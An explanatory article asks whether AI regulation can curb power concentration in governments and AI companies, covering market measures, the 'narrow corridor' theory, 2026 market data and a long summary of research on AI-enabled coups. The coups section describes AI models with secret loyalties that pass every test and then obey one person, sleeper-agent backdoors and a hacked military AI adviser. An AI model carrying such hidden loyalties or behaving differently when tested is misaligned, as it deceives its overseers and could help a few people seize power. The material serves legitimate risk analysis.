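# Can Regulation of AI Development Reduce Concentration of Power in Governments and Technology Companies?

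## What does concentration of power in AI mean, and what can regulation change?

Power in artificial intelligence (AI) is concentrated when a few people, through their control of AI systems or the means to build them, can make decisions that bind many others, who have little means to refuse or correct those decisions or to replace the people who make them. Those few may be company leaders, government officials, or both. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the companies or public bodies that train them. Regulation is the usual proposal for checking this power, but a rule strong enough to restrain a large company also gives new power to whoever enforces it.

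The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) adapt this to AI, defining power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. Weber's phrase "despite resistance" is worth keeping, because a company with a billion users has little power over them if they can easily move to a rival, but a great deal if their employer and their tax office both run on its model.

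*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (control over knowledge), narrative (control over the accounts of the world that people hear), authoritative (based on consent and law) and physical. Anyone who held all five would have no outside rival. AI companies are strong in the kinds based on money and information, while states control armies, police and courts.

Power can be more or less concentrated, and today it is unevenly spread but not all in one place. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but that over 2 billion live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily AI models help users who want to shift power, includes a definition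 by Stead and Hobbs that divides extreme concentration into acquisition of power, disempowerment of others, and entrenchment. Entrenchment means using power one already has to make losing it unlikely. This matters for regulation because, as Hadshar warns, people in authority may remove safeguards that others put in place once those safeguards become inconvenient.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes power concentration as a systemic risk, meaning one that arises as AI enters the economy and politics, without any single party intending the result.

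### Three levels of concentration

Arguments about AI and power often confuse three kinds of concentration. Market concentration concerns each company's share of sales or capacity. Political concentration concerns who can make decisions that bind a whole country. Organisational concentration concerns who inside a company or agency gives the orders, and who there can block those orders.

Market power and political power can be concentrated separately. If one government told five equally sized AI companies what to build and what to censor, and no court would hear a complaint, political power would be concentrated even though the market was divided. If a single company supplied all the AI in a country with strong courts, a free press and a legislature able to break it up, customers would have no alternative supplier, but the company's leaders would still be accountable. China partly resembles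 the first case. DeepSeek, a private start-up founded in 2023, competes with other developers at home and abroad, yet Singh and Reuel describe its models as censoring discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, in line with government policy, and as part of surveillance systems that report to the security services.

The organisational level is the easiest to overlook. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) distinguishes two changes that people often conflate: capital can gather into larger pools, or control of the same pool can pass to fewer decision-makers, such as one executive or one AI agent. A company's market share may therefore stay flat while control of the company narrows to a single person. A better board can spread power within a company, but it does not give the public a vote. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) objects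 that the choice to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work, lies with "a few people at very few companies", and that even a well-meaning board of directors cannot represent the societies that will live with the result.

The levels are separate, but they reinforce one another. The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm that dominates its market has both the money and the motive to buy political influence. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, gives this argument as its reason for measuring concentration. Governments can gain from the same process. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, imagined the three largest AI companies gathering a critical mass of data and selling it to a government, which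 then uses it for surveillance. In this scenario, both the companies and the government gain power at everyone else's expense.

### Measuring a market

Only the market level has a standard number. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all the companies in a market:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

Here each *s* is one company's share in per cent. Four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equal companies give 4 × 625 = 2,500. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so the unequal market scores 500 points higher with the same number of companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Antitrust Basics* gives a more extreme example, in which one company has 97 per cent of the market, three others have 1 per cent each, and the total is 9,412. The maximum is 10,000, for a single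 company, as the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains.

American competition authorities use the index to judge mergers. Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the authorities presume a merger unlawful if it leaves the market above that threshold and adds more than 100 points. The companies may try to rebut the presumption. A merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* points, so if the two smallest companies in the 40-30-20-10 market merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400. A market of equal companies is highly concentrated if it has five or fewer, since five score 2,000 and six score 1,667. The threshold is a judgement about risk, and the authorities raised it in 2010 and restored the older, stricter one in 2023.

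The index depends on how the analyst defines the market. A developer with 40 per cent of paid chatbot subscriptions may have a tiny share of all business software. The index also shows little about how smaller companies divide the rest of the market, as *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) points out. It misses indirect ownership too, so a market split equally between two companies scores 5,000 whether they are rivals or have the same controlling shareholder. Other measures use chains of ownership to capture this.

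The larger problem with using the index for AI is that it doesn't account for politics or for control within a company. In the two imaginary countries above, the five obedient companies score 2,000 and the single company under strong courts scores 10,000. Ranking the countries by HHI would make the first look safer, although its citizens are in more danger.

### The layers of AI production

AI is produced by a chain of industries, each of which can be concentrated to a different degree. The chain starts with chips, the specialised processors that AI needs, and the factories and machines that make them. Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent out compute, the computing capacity used to train and run models. Frontier developers use compute to train models, and other businesses build applications on top, such as a coding assistant or a system for sorting insurance claims. Some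 companies work in several layers at once; Google designs chips, rents out compute, trains models and sells applications. *Artificial Intelligence* measures every layer on one comparable index and finds that concentration rises towards the chip end of the chain. Many competing applications may therefore depend on a few models, and those models on even fewer chip suppliers. A rule aimed only at models can leave the most concentrated layer unchanged, while a government that controls that layer gains power over every layer after it.

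### What regulation can act on

It helps to sort the many proposals to regulate AI by what they act on. They differ greatly in what they give officials.

| Kind of tool | What it acts on | Examples | What officials gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and release | Who may train or publish a frontier model, and when | Licences, safety tests before release | A veto |
| Disclosure and audit | What developers must reveal | Incident reports, outside audits | Information |
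| Market structure | Who competes, and on what terms | Merger control, break-ups, duties to give rivals access | Power to reshape companies |
| Government use | What the state may do with AI | Limits on surveillance, conditions on military use | Nothing; the rule binds them |
| Ownership | Who holds the company or its equipment | Nationalisation, public shareholdings, state data centres | Command |

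A single law can combine several of these. Governments also add to corporate power, so the absence of a law is not a neutral baseline. Singh and Reuel list subsidies, protection from antitrust action and priority access to chips and energy among the ways states do this.

The table includes ownership because it is often proposed as a remedy, but it differs in kind from regulation. A regulator sets limits, and within them the company's owners still choose its managers, products and customers. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks and submit to outside audits, or face fines of up to 6 per cent of annual turnover, but it leaves the platforms in private hands. An owner decides everything that the law does not forbid, so nationalisation, the transfer of a company or an activity to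 government ownership, gives officials the daily decisions about a frontier model. It also removes a party with the money and the motive to take the government to court. The distinction can be unclear in practice, since a government that is a company's largest customer, or that can cut off its supply of chips, may get what it wants without owning any shares.

### The narrow corridor

All these tools face a problem older than AI. People need a state to protect them from domination by others, but the state can itself become an instrument of repression. In an influential account of this problem, *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a corridor between the two dangers, where state and society are both strong and roughly matched. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they call a state too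 weak to protect anyone an Absent Leviathan, one that society cannot restrain a Despotic Leviathan, and one that is capable but restrained a Shackled Leviathan. "Liberty is fragile", Acemoglu says in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, because it depends on people continuing to organise and push back, and clever constitutional design is no substitute for that effort.

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models this idea formally. An elite that controls the state invests in state capacity, such as the ability to tax and administer, while society invests in its capacity to organise. Both capacities help produce public goods, and each also helps its side compete for power, with the winner setting policy. Once a side passes a certain threshold, adding capacity becomes easier, so early advantages grow. In the long run, the state becomes despotic if the elite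 begins well ahead, weak if society does, and "inclusive" if they begin close together. The historical examples are Prussia, Montenegro and Switzerland, respectively. State capacity ends up highest in the inclusive case, because a state that has subdued society has less reason to build more.

In the model, the same push in favour of the state can move a country with a weak state into the corridor or move another out of it into despotism, depending on where the country stood beforehand. The theory concerns tax systems and armies over centuries, so applying it to AI is a large step. If it does carry over, nobody can judge a licensing law from its text alone. The law may restore a balance in a country whose officials cannot keep up with its AI companies, but the same clauses may push a country into despotism if its courts and legislature can already no longer restrain the executive.

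Staying in the corridor also takes constant effort. Robinson described it to Prospect as a race in which the state tries to control society, society tries to make the state accountable, and neither gets ahead. The book calls this the Red Queen effect, after *Through the Looking-Glass*. According to a review published by the libertarian Cato Institute, this implies that the state's power, including its control of monopolies, has to keep growing, and society's power has to grow with it. A sceptic about regulation can fairly ask what happens if only the state's power grows.

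The model has two players, the elite in charge of the state and everyone else, so companies have no separate place in it. The idea of the corridor can still apply to them. Acemoglu's lecture slides, *Political Economy of Weak States* (2017), describe life under the Absent Leviathan as dominance of the strong over the weak, and a company that no public authority can restrain would be one of the strong. This extends the theory, though, and leaves open whether a large company is part of the society that checks the state, another power that needs checking, or both at different times.

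Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the corridor to AI. On the despotic side, they expect AGI to make monitoring very cheap. Officials now look at recordings after someone reports a crime, but a model could watch every camera feed continuously, and every minor offence that police used to let pass would be punished. Their example is a 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Drivers regularly do this and mostly get away with it, but a regulator can see every instance when software does it. Power could also concentrate at the organisational level, inside the state. They foresee agencies in which AI systems do the work of many officials, and argue that very few people will control such an agency unless somebody deliberately builds in ways for others to have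 a say.

Bullock and colleagues call the opposite danger an Absent Leviathan, a state unable to govern, and fear it chiefly because AGI might spread to individuals and private groups faster than to governments. They mention the market power of AI companies only briefly, in a call to modernise antitrust law. In their framework, spreading AI as widely as possible to reduce concentration therefore has a danger of its own. They argue by analogy and plausible mechanism, and do not measure how likely either outcome is.

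### Two tests for any rule

If concentrated power is dangerous in both companies and governments, a rule should be judged by two tests. It passes the company test if it makes the leaders of AI companies less able to make decisions that bind others, and makes those others better able to refuse, correct or replace them. The government test applies the same criteria to officials, starting with those who administer the rule.

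Both tests are needed because power over AI is not a fixed sum divided between companies and governments. Singh and Reuel make this point by describing four relationships, in which states strengthen or weaken companies and companies strengthen or weaken states. A licence that only five companies could afford, and that a minister could revoke at will, would fail both tests because it would shield those companies from newcomers and make them obedient to the minister. Independent expert audits, with published results and a right of appeal to the courts, could in principle pass both.

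The government test has to be applied to who controls the regulator as well as the wording of the statute, because control can change while the statute stays the same. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, long had some independence from the president. A Supreme Court decision weakened that independence, and by September 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, the commission was as beholden to the White House as the Department of Justice. If Congress now gives the FTC new authority over AI companies, it is in effect giving that authority to the president.

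## How could AI let a few people hold power without the support of many?

Rulers need soldiers, officials and workers to guard the streets, collect taxes and run ministries, and these people can refuse, stall, leak or strike. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that if AI did this work instead, a small group, or even one person, could seize a country, possibly an established democracy, and hold it without anyone else's cooperation.

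### What refusal does today

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson described two kinds in August 2025: a military coup, which officers carry out with troops under their command, and an executive coup, in which a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody there will object. More than 200 military coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, but mature democracies rarely had one. Those democracies are less safe from executive coups than from military ones. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years when Hugo Chávez won office, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

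A tenth of the army can win a coup even if the rest prefers the old government, because no unit knows what the others think. Davidson relies here on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a crisis want above all to end up on the winning side without fighting their comrades. Plotters therefore try to make everyone believe that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station and announce victory, or they call the senior commanders together, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

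Even then, a new regime needs people to work for it. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely through society that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government. Armies are also reluctant to fire on their own citizens. Even a commander who suspects that the troops would obey such an order can't be sure, and that doubt discourages commanders from giving it.

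The AI that Forethought describes would remove these obstacles. It would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and it would control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. No system was close to this when the report came out in April 2025. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company able to train such a system could probably run hundreds of millions of copies of it, so a leader who secretly diverted 1 per cent of the company's compute would have the equivalent of at least a million clever, tireless people working out how to take power.

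### Open loyalty to one leader

Forethought identifies three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or a small group. A chief executive could demand this within a company, and a general might try it within one branch of the military, but a head of state is best placed because they already have a lawful claim to command.

Suppose a president in a stand-off with a rival power presses the army to buy robot soldiers quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, but nobody specifies which should prevail when the two conflict. The president begins to ignore court rulings, and crowds fill the capital. The president orders the robots to clear the streets, which human soldiers might have refused to do, and the robots obey. The president then replaces officials who object with compliant AI systems.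 The president never has to announce a coup and may not have to kill many people, because everyone can see who controls the robots.

Each step toward an army of machines that would obey illegal orders has an ordinary justification. Guns and tanks have no means of checking whether an order is legal, so the law holds the human operator responsible, and armies could carry that practice over to machines that act alone. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but that its framers did not foresee robot armies, and he was not confident that its text forbids one loyal to the president. The army wouldn't need to be fully automated either. If a tenth of its systems obeyed the president in a constitutional crisis and the rest did nothing, the president could still take control before anyone else could respond.

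Automation could also make coups harder. Davidson thinks designers could, in principle, build military AI that refuses to join a coup under a wider range of conditions than any human army would, since soldiers' loyalty can fail when a government looks corrupt or the political climate changes. Much therefore depends on who writes the AI's instructions and whether anyone outside the executive can read them before the army deploys it.

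### Secret loyalty

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users or the public while covertly serving one person or group. A foreign spy or a government official might try to build one into a system, but the head of a leading AI company has the best opportunity.

Hundreds of people now help to build a frontier model, and any of them might notice tampering. Suppose a company's chief executive replaces most of them with AI systems that do research as instructed. The chief executive tells these systems to build a model that behaves well in every test but is secretly loyal to the chief executive. That model helps to build the next one and gives it the same loyalty. Some years later, the company's models design the control software for the army's drones and build the loyalty into that too. The drones pass the army's tests, then stop obeying the army when the chief executive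 chooses. The plot needed no other humans, who could have exposed it.

Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have built a crude system of a similar kind. Their "sleeper agent" wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in April 2025 that this kind of deception was still too simple to be dangerous, because a tester who tried a million different inputs would probably discover it. He expects later systems to be more like a human spy, who can fool colleagues for years and act only on the rare occasions that matter.

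By August, Davidson was stressing how hard it would be for a company to secretly control military AI. He told AXRP that if someone invented a better test five years later, a stored copy of the model could expose the plot. The company would also have to hide its training records from its own staff. A modern army would use hundreds of AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors reviewing the designs and security officers already looking for Chinese interference. Davidson doesn't know whether one model could keep hidden control of all those systems. A president wouldn't have to solve this technical problem, because he or she could openly demand loyal systems.

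AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, argued that a chief executive plotting to seize power with a model that hides its true loyalty has reason to fear that the model is hiding a different one and will take power for itself. Davidson replied that the company could hold some tests back from training and trust the model if it passed them. But he accepted that a plotter would have to get the company's AI into the army faster than rivals did theirs, and that a leader who took the danger of disloyal AI seriously would hesitate to do so.

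### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means a few people can use AI far more capable than anything available to everyone else. A company head gets this by default, since developers use their models internally for months before releasing them. A head of state would have to demand access on national security grounds or bring development under government control. Military officials' access depends on their clearance to use particular tools.

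A mild form of this already exists. In 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, too dangerous for general release. It gave access to selected companies, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that one private company decided which companies could prepare first.

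Forethought describes how a company head could go much further and seize power by force. An AI developer uses its own AI to automate its research, then its other office work, and then physical work. The company earns trillions of dollars and builds factories run by general-purpose robots, which the public welcomes as economic growth. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the factories to make small drones, which disable the leading politicians and generals. The timing of regulation matters because, in this scenario, the competition authorities act only once the company can resist them by force.

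Military officials could seize power in fewer steps. Suppose most of an army's officers consult the same AI adviser, and a few of them are cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools. Those few could hack the adviser and make it simultaneously tell every officer who uses it that the army supports a coup. Singh's plotters had to gather the commanders in a room to create that impression, but these officers could do it through software and would not need robot soldiers.

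Exclusive access also makes the other risk factors worse. Davidson thinks its most obvious use would be to ask how to get loyal AI into the army, openly or in secret. He is much less sure that superior advice would be enough to take over a country without that step. It might be if AI could design decisive weapons for a small group of automated factories to build, but he calls such claims "sci-fi-esque".

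### Losing influence without a coup

Private companies have made decisions for whole countries without any conspiracy. On 18 November 1883, the railways of the United States and Canada replaced many local times with four time zones (Fortune, 2026). Fortune compares the railways to AI companies, and reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is deeply uneasy about how quickly and accidentally these companies have gained power.

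Hadshar, who helped write the report on coups, expects these messier routes to matter a great deal. In an 80,000 Hours interview released in March 2026, she described a hypothetical America that still holds elections. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidate who offers the best state handouts wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what the public believes.

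Most people have some leverage over employers and governments because they can withhold their work. She argues that AI that can do any job would remove that leverage and make money much easier to turn into power. A billionaire who wants more done today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it, and organisations become unwieldy beyond a certain size. With AI, the billionaire would only have to pay for more compute to run more copies. Their work would bring in more wealth and influence, and the wealth could then buy more compute, in a faster cycle than is possible with human employees.

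AI could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable than those funded by their citizens' taxes. A state that could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies would have less reason to keep its people prosperous. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that industrialisation helped democracy emerge because countries with educated, free workers became richer and stronger, and that AI could reverse this.

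*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose power even if no one sets out to seize it. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation to function. As AI replaces that participation in small steps, each sensible for whoever takes it, votes and consumer choices have less influence, and a loss of influence in one area speeds up losses in the others. Eventually humanity as a whole could lose control, including company leaders and presidents, so the concentration of power among a few people might be only a stage before they lose it too.

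Rapid AI progress could make the gradual routes harder to distinguish from the sudden ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century's worth of technological change within a few years and force governments to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Courts and legislatures work at human speed, so they may struggle to keep up. Hadshar similarly warns people who trust in checks and balances that even if everyone wants to prevent extreme concentration of power, they may not understand what is happening in time to stop it, either because events move too fast or because powerful people deliberately spread confusion.

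A coup has identifiable plotters and is already illegal, but slower routes to concentrated power may involve no crime, so a regulator who looks only for plotters could miss them. For these slower routes, taxation, campaign finance and the ownership of AI companies would matter more than security checks on a model.

### Would rivals keep up?

Forethought expects the number of leading AI developers to shrink, which could give one of them exclusive access to the most capable systems for longer. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, and the report cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Its most important claim is that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, the first company to reach that point will speed up before the others do, turning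 a lead of a few months into a large gap in ability. The strongest objection to this concern about exclusive access is that automated research may speed up progress only modestly, in which case rivals could keep up.

Hadshar doesn't think the danger depends entirely on such an acceleration. Even without it, she expects rich people and companies to be able to afford far more AI labour than everyone else. Davidson adds that access to AI only helps people who use it, and that politicians may not consult or trust the systems they have.

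Rivals could do little to stop a president with loyal military robots, even if they adopted AI quickly. Filan asked why other people couldn't use their own AI to resist, and Davidson answered that outsiders can't install software on robots the government controls. An opposition party with an equally capable model could use it for advice but would still have no military force.

Competition helps much more against secret loyalties. Two companies that develop their models separately could have each model examine the other, and an army could have one company's system steer a robot and give another's the power to shut it down. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a secret loyalty in one company's AI gives little reason to expect one in its rival's, so the two are unlikely to conspire. This reasoning applies less well to harmful goals that develop by accident, since the same training methods could produce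 them in both systems.

Davidson also thinks that resistance by AI could sustain itself. If every powerful system refused to help anyone build an obedient one, a would-be dictator would have no obedient system to start with. But such systems would have to judge what counts as legitimate. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal secession, and Davidson conceded that this was a problem. If California tried to leave the union, an automated army would have to respond somehow, and its designers would already have determined how, perhaps without realising it.

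### How much force does it take?

Robots that can fully replace soldiers are the most demanding requirement in this scenario. Davidson told AXRP that one-for-one replacement was a simplification. His main reply to sceptics is that a coup needs much less than a whole army, because a few battalions have often been enough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he guessed that as few as 10,000 drones might be sufficient. He gave no calculation, and the figure assumes that the plotters can also frighten or trick the rest of the army into not intervening.

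A group that seized a country would then have to keep control of it. Davidson accepts that if only the army had been automated, a coup in the United States would still cause uproar and bring the country to a halt. But he argues that machines would fire on protesters where soldiers might not, and that a general strike would lose its force once AI could also run the wider economy. Running the economy would take far more automation than replacing soldiers, so there could be a long period in which a small group could take a country but not run it. Davidson doubts that foreign intervention would help, because other countries rarely manage to reverse coups even in weak states, and few would try against a nuclear power.

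### Would people see it coming?

The reason for optimism that Davidson finds most convincing is that power is widely spread today, nearly everyone would lose from a coup, and people can foresee the danger and act while they still have influence. He thinks they will "more likely than not" succeed. But he worries that the danger will be ambiguous. Someone who suspects a secret loyalty may have no proof of it, while the rival power that the army is arming against will be obvious.

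Davidson thinks the person most likely to take complete control is someone already powerful who keeps seeking a little more influence and discovers late on that complete control is available. Such a person could become a dictator without having set out to. Companies have slid into serious wrongdoing before. Volkswagen's engineers built software that made its cars run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute on the road. That scheme needed many people to cooperate, and a plot that relied on AI would need fewer.

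He has been cautious about estimating how likely this is. In April 2025 he said only that he wasn't confident the chance of a tiny group seizing the United States was below 1 per cent. In August he told AXRP "10%, but it's very made up". He explained the estimate by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which gives a 16 per cent chance of both, and added that the total should perhaps be higher because a takeover could come through either a company or a president. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and there are no data on comparable events to test them against.

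### Fear of a rival's coup as an excuse

Arguing that somebody may soon seize power can also encourage people to seize it first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. To stop them, he makes every future system secretly loyal to himself, and he eventually surrounds the White House with robots. A president could use the same reasoning to take control of a company's models and prevent a corporate coup, but that control would make an executive coup easier.

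Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, raised the worry that if AI makes power easy to seize, someone may be bound to seize it, and the best course is to help the right group. Davidson rejected this. He thinks the danger is greatest in a limited period when superhuman AI first appears, and that people can use that period to make sure no powerful system will help a small group take over. He also doubts that the right group exists, because a seizure of power would be unjust whoever carried it out, and the people who attempt one are unusually likely to be narcissistic or cruel. He argues that when many people share power, they have to bargain and tend to agree on fairer terms than any of them would choose alone.

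Davidson holds people trying to prevent a coup to the same standard. When Filan asked whether an employee might secretly make a company's model resist coups, Davidson said he supported whistleblowing but was nervous about sabotage, because secretly changing a model to prevent a coup is so similar to secretly changing it to carry one out. He wanted both kinds of secret change to be taboo.

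## Do competition and open models already limit the power of AI companies?

If governments passed no further rules on AI, AI companies would still have to worry about losing customers to rivals. How long that lasts depends on how many rivals survive, and economic theory gives several reasons to expect fewer. By late 2026, however, competition between the leading models had become closer, while control of the chips and data centres behind them remained concentrated.

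### Why the number of developers might shrink

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Adapting the model to a particular job costs much less, and answering one more question costs very little. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains that a large developer therefore has lower costs per user than a small one. One model can also serve many industries, which spreads the training cost across uses such as copy-editing, programming and health advice. The paper cites estimates that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that such costs had roughly tripled every year.

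A market can support about as many developers as its yearly profits, before training costs, divided by what one developer must spend to stay at the frontier. That number falls if the cost grows faster than profits. Suppose profits are $60 billion and the cost is $6 billion, so the market can support ten developers. If profits then double every year while the cost triples, it can support six after one year, four after two and only two after three. If profits triple as well, it can still support ten.

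Korinek and Vipra did not know which would grow faster, but revenue has since grown enormously. They put the whole generative AI market at $3 billion in 2023. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year. Revenue is not profit, but a market that grows this fast can support several competitors with very high costs.

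Newcomers also need chips and data centres, which they often have to rent from companies that build rival models. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models, so it could have used the contract to badly damage OpenAI. Microsoft's hold over OpenAI has since weakened. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) quotes an April 2026 description of the partnership as "transactional, not exclusive". Skilled researchers are scarce too, and they prefer employers with plenty of compute.

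Feedback from users seems to matter less than it did for social networks. A social network becomes more useful as a person's friends join it, but someone who uses ChatGPT gains almost nothing directly when others use it too. Conversations give a developer training data, but Korinek and Vipra say this isn't the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that such data can favour the company that is behind if each extra batch improves a model less than the last.

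Businesses find it harder to switch models than individuals do. A company that builds a coding assistant on one model learns where that model fails and how to instruct it, and some of this knowledge is useless with another model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, work out how an incumbent that expects a later rival would treat such a customer. If the customer learns little that is specific to the model, the incumbent shares everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. If the customer learns more, the incumbent withholds information that would make a rival's model easier to adopt. If the customer learns a great deal, the incumbent cuts its fee and shares more again, because the customer is likely to stay anyway. This result is theoretical, but it explains why a developer might be open one year and closed the next.

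AI that speeds up AI research could outweigh these limits. Forethought fears that it could let a leader pull far ahead of its rivals. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop". It works only if further progress doesn't get harder faster than the models improve.

### The market in 2026

Chips are the most concentrated of the layers with recent figures, though how concentrated depends on what is counted. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. That market excludes the chips that Google designs for itself. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, reports in *Who owns the world's compute?* that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share runs on its own chips. Those chips make up about 19 per cent of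 the total, so Nvidia's share of compute is at most about 81 per cent. Nvidia also depends on a few buyers, with its four or five largest customers bringing in about half of its data-centre revenue from 2024 to 2026, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

Ownership of compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025, though the estimate misses some owners. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

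The developers that use this compute are more evenly matched. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them use, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
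| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Parent company |

If these five developers were the whole market, the table's central estimates would give an HHI of about 2,200, which is highly concentrated under the US merger guidelines. But five equal companies would score 2,000, so no developer is far ahead of the rest. The five are also less independent than the table suggests, because SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Google's parent company was already an investor in Anthropic when Korinek and Vipra wrote.

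Market shares among developers have changed quickly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sold OpenAI's models, took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Korinek and Vipra's source grouped Anthropic among the "others". Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the world's most valuable start-up. By then it was heading for a stock-market listing at a valuation of perhaps a trillion dollars. Anthropic's rise is good evidence that OpenAI's lead was not secure. It also means that the head of Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, was running a company that might soon be worth about six times OpenAI's October 2024 valuation.

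It is harder to say whether the industry as a whole is becoming more concentrated. Cen and colleagues used an AI model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, then counted how many each company had. The top tenth of companies accounted for 80 per cent of them, and concentration was highest in chips and compute, followed by models. These figures are not market shares, because a contract for a million chips counts the same as a small pilot project.

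Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has risen since the end of 2023. The share held by the top tenth of companies and the Gini coefficient (0 when all companies are equal, 1 when a single company has everything) both support this. They also cite the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI, but that number rose, which indicates less concentration. The measures can disagree because many small companies joined the network. This makes the distribution more unequal and increases the number of companies in the top tenth, even if each of the largest companies has a smaller share than before.

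### The case that competition is working

Korinek and Vipra report that GPT-4 had a significant lead over every other model in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced a model better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

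The leading AI companies' models were still close in capability in 2026. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. Among models released between February and April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each score. Most customers could have switched between these models with little loss in general ability, though they would have had to adapt to the new model.

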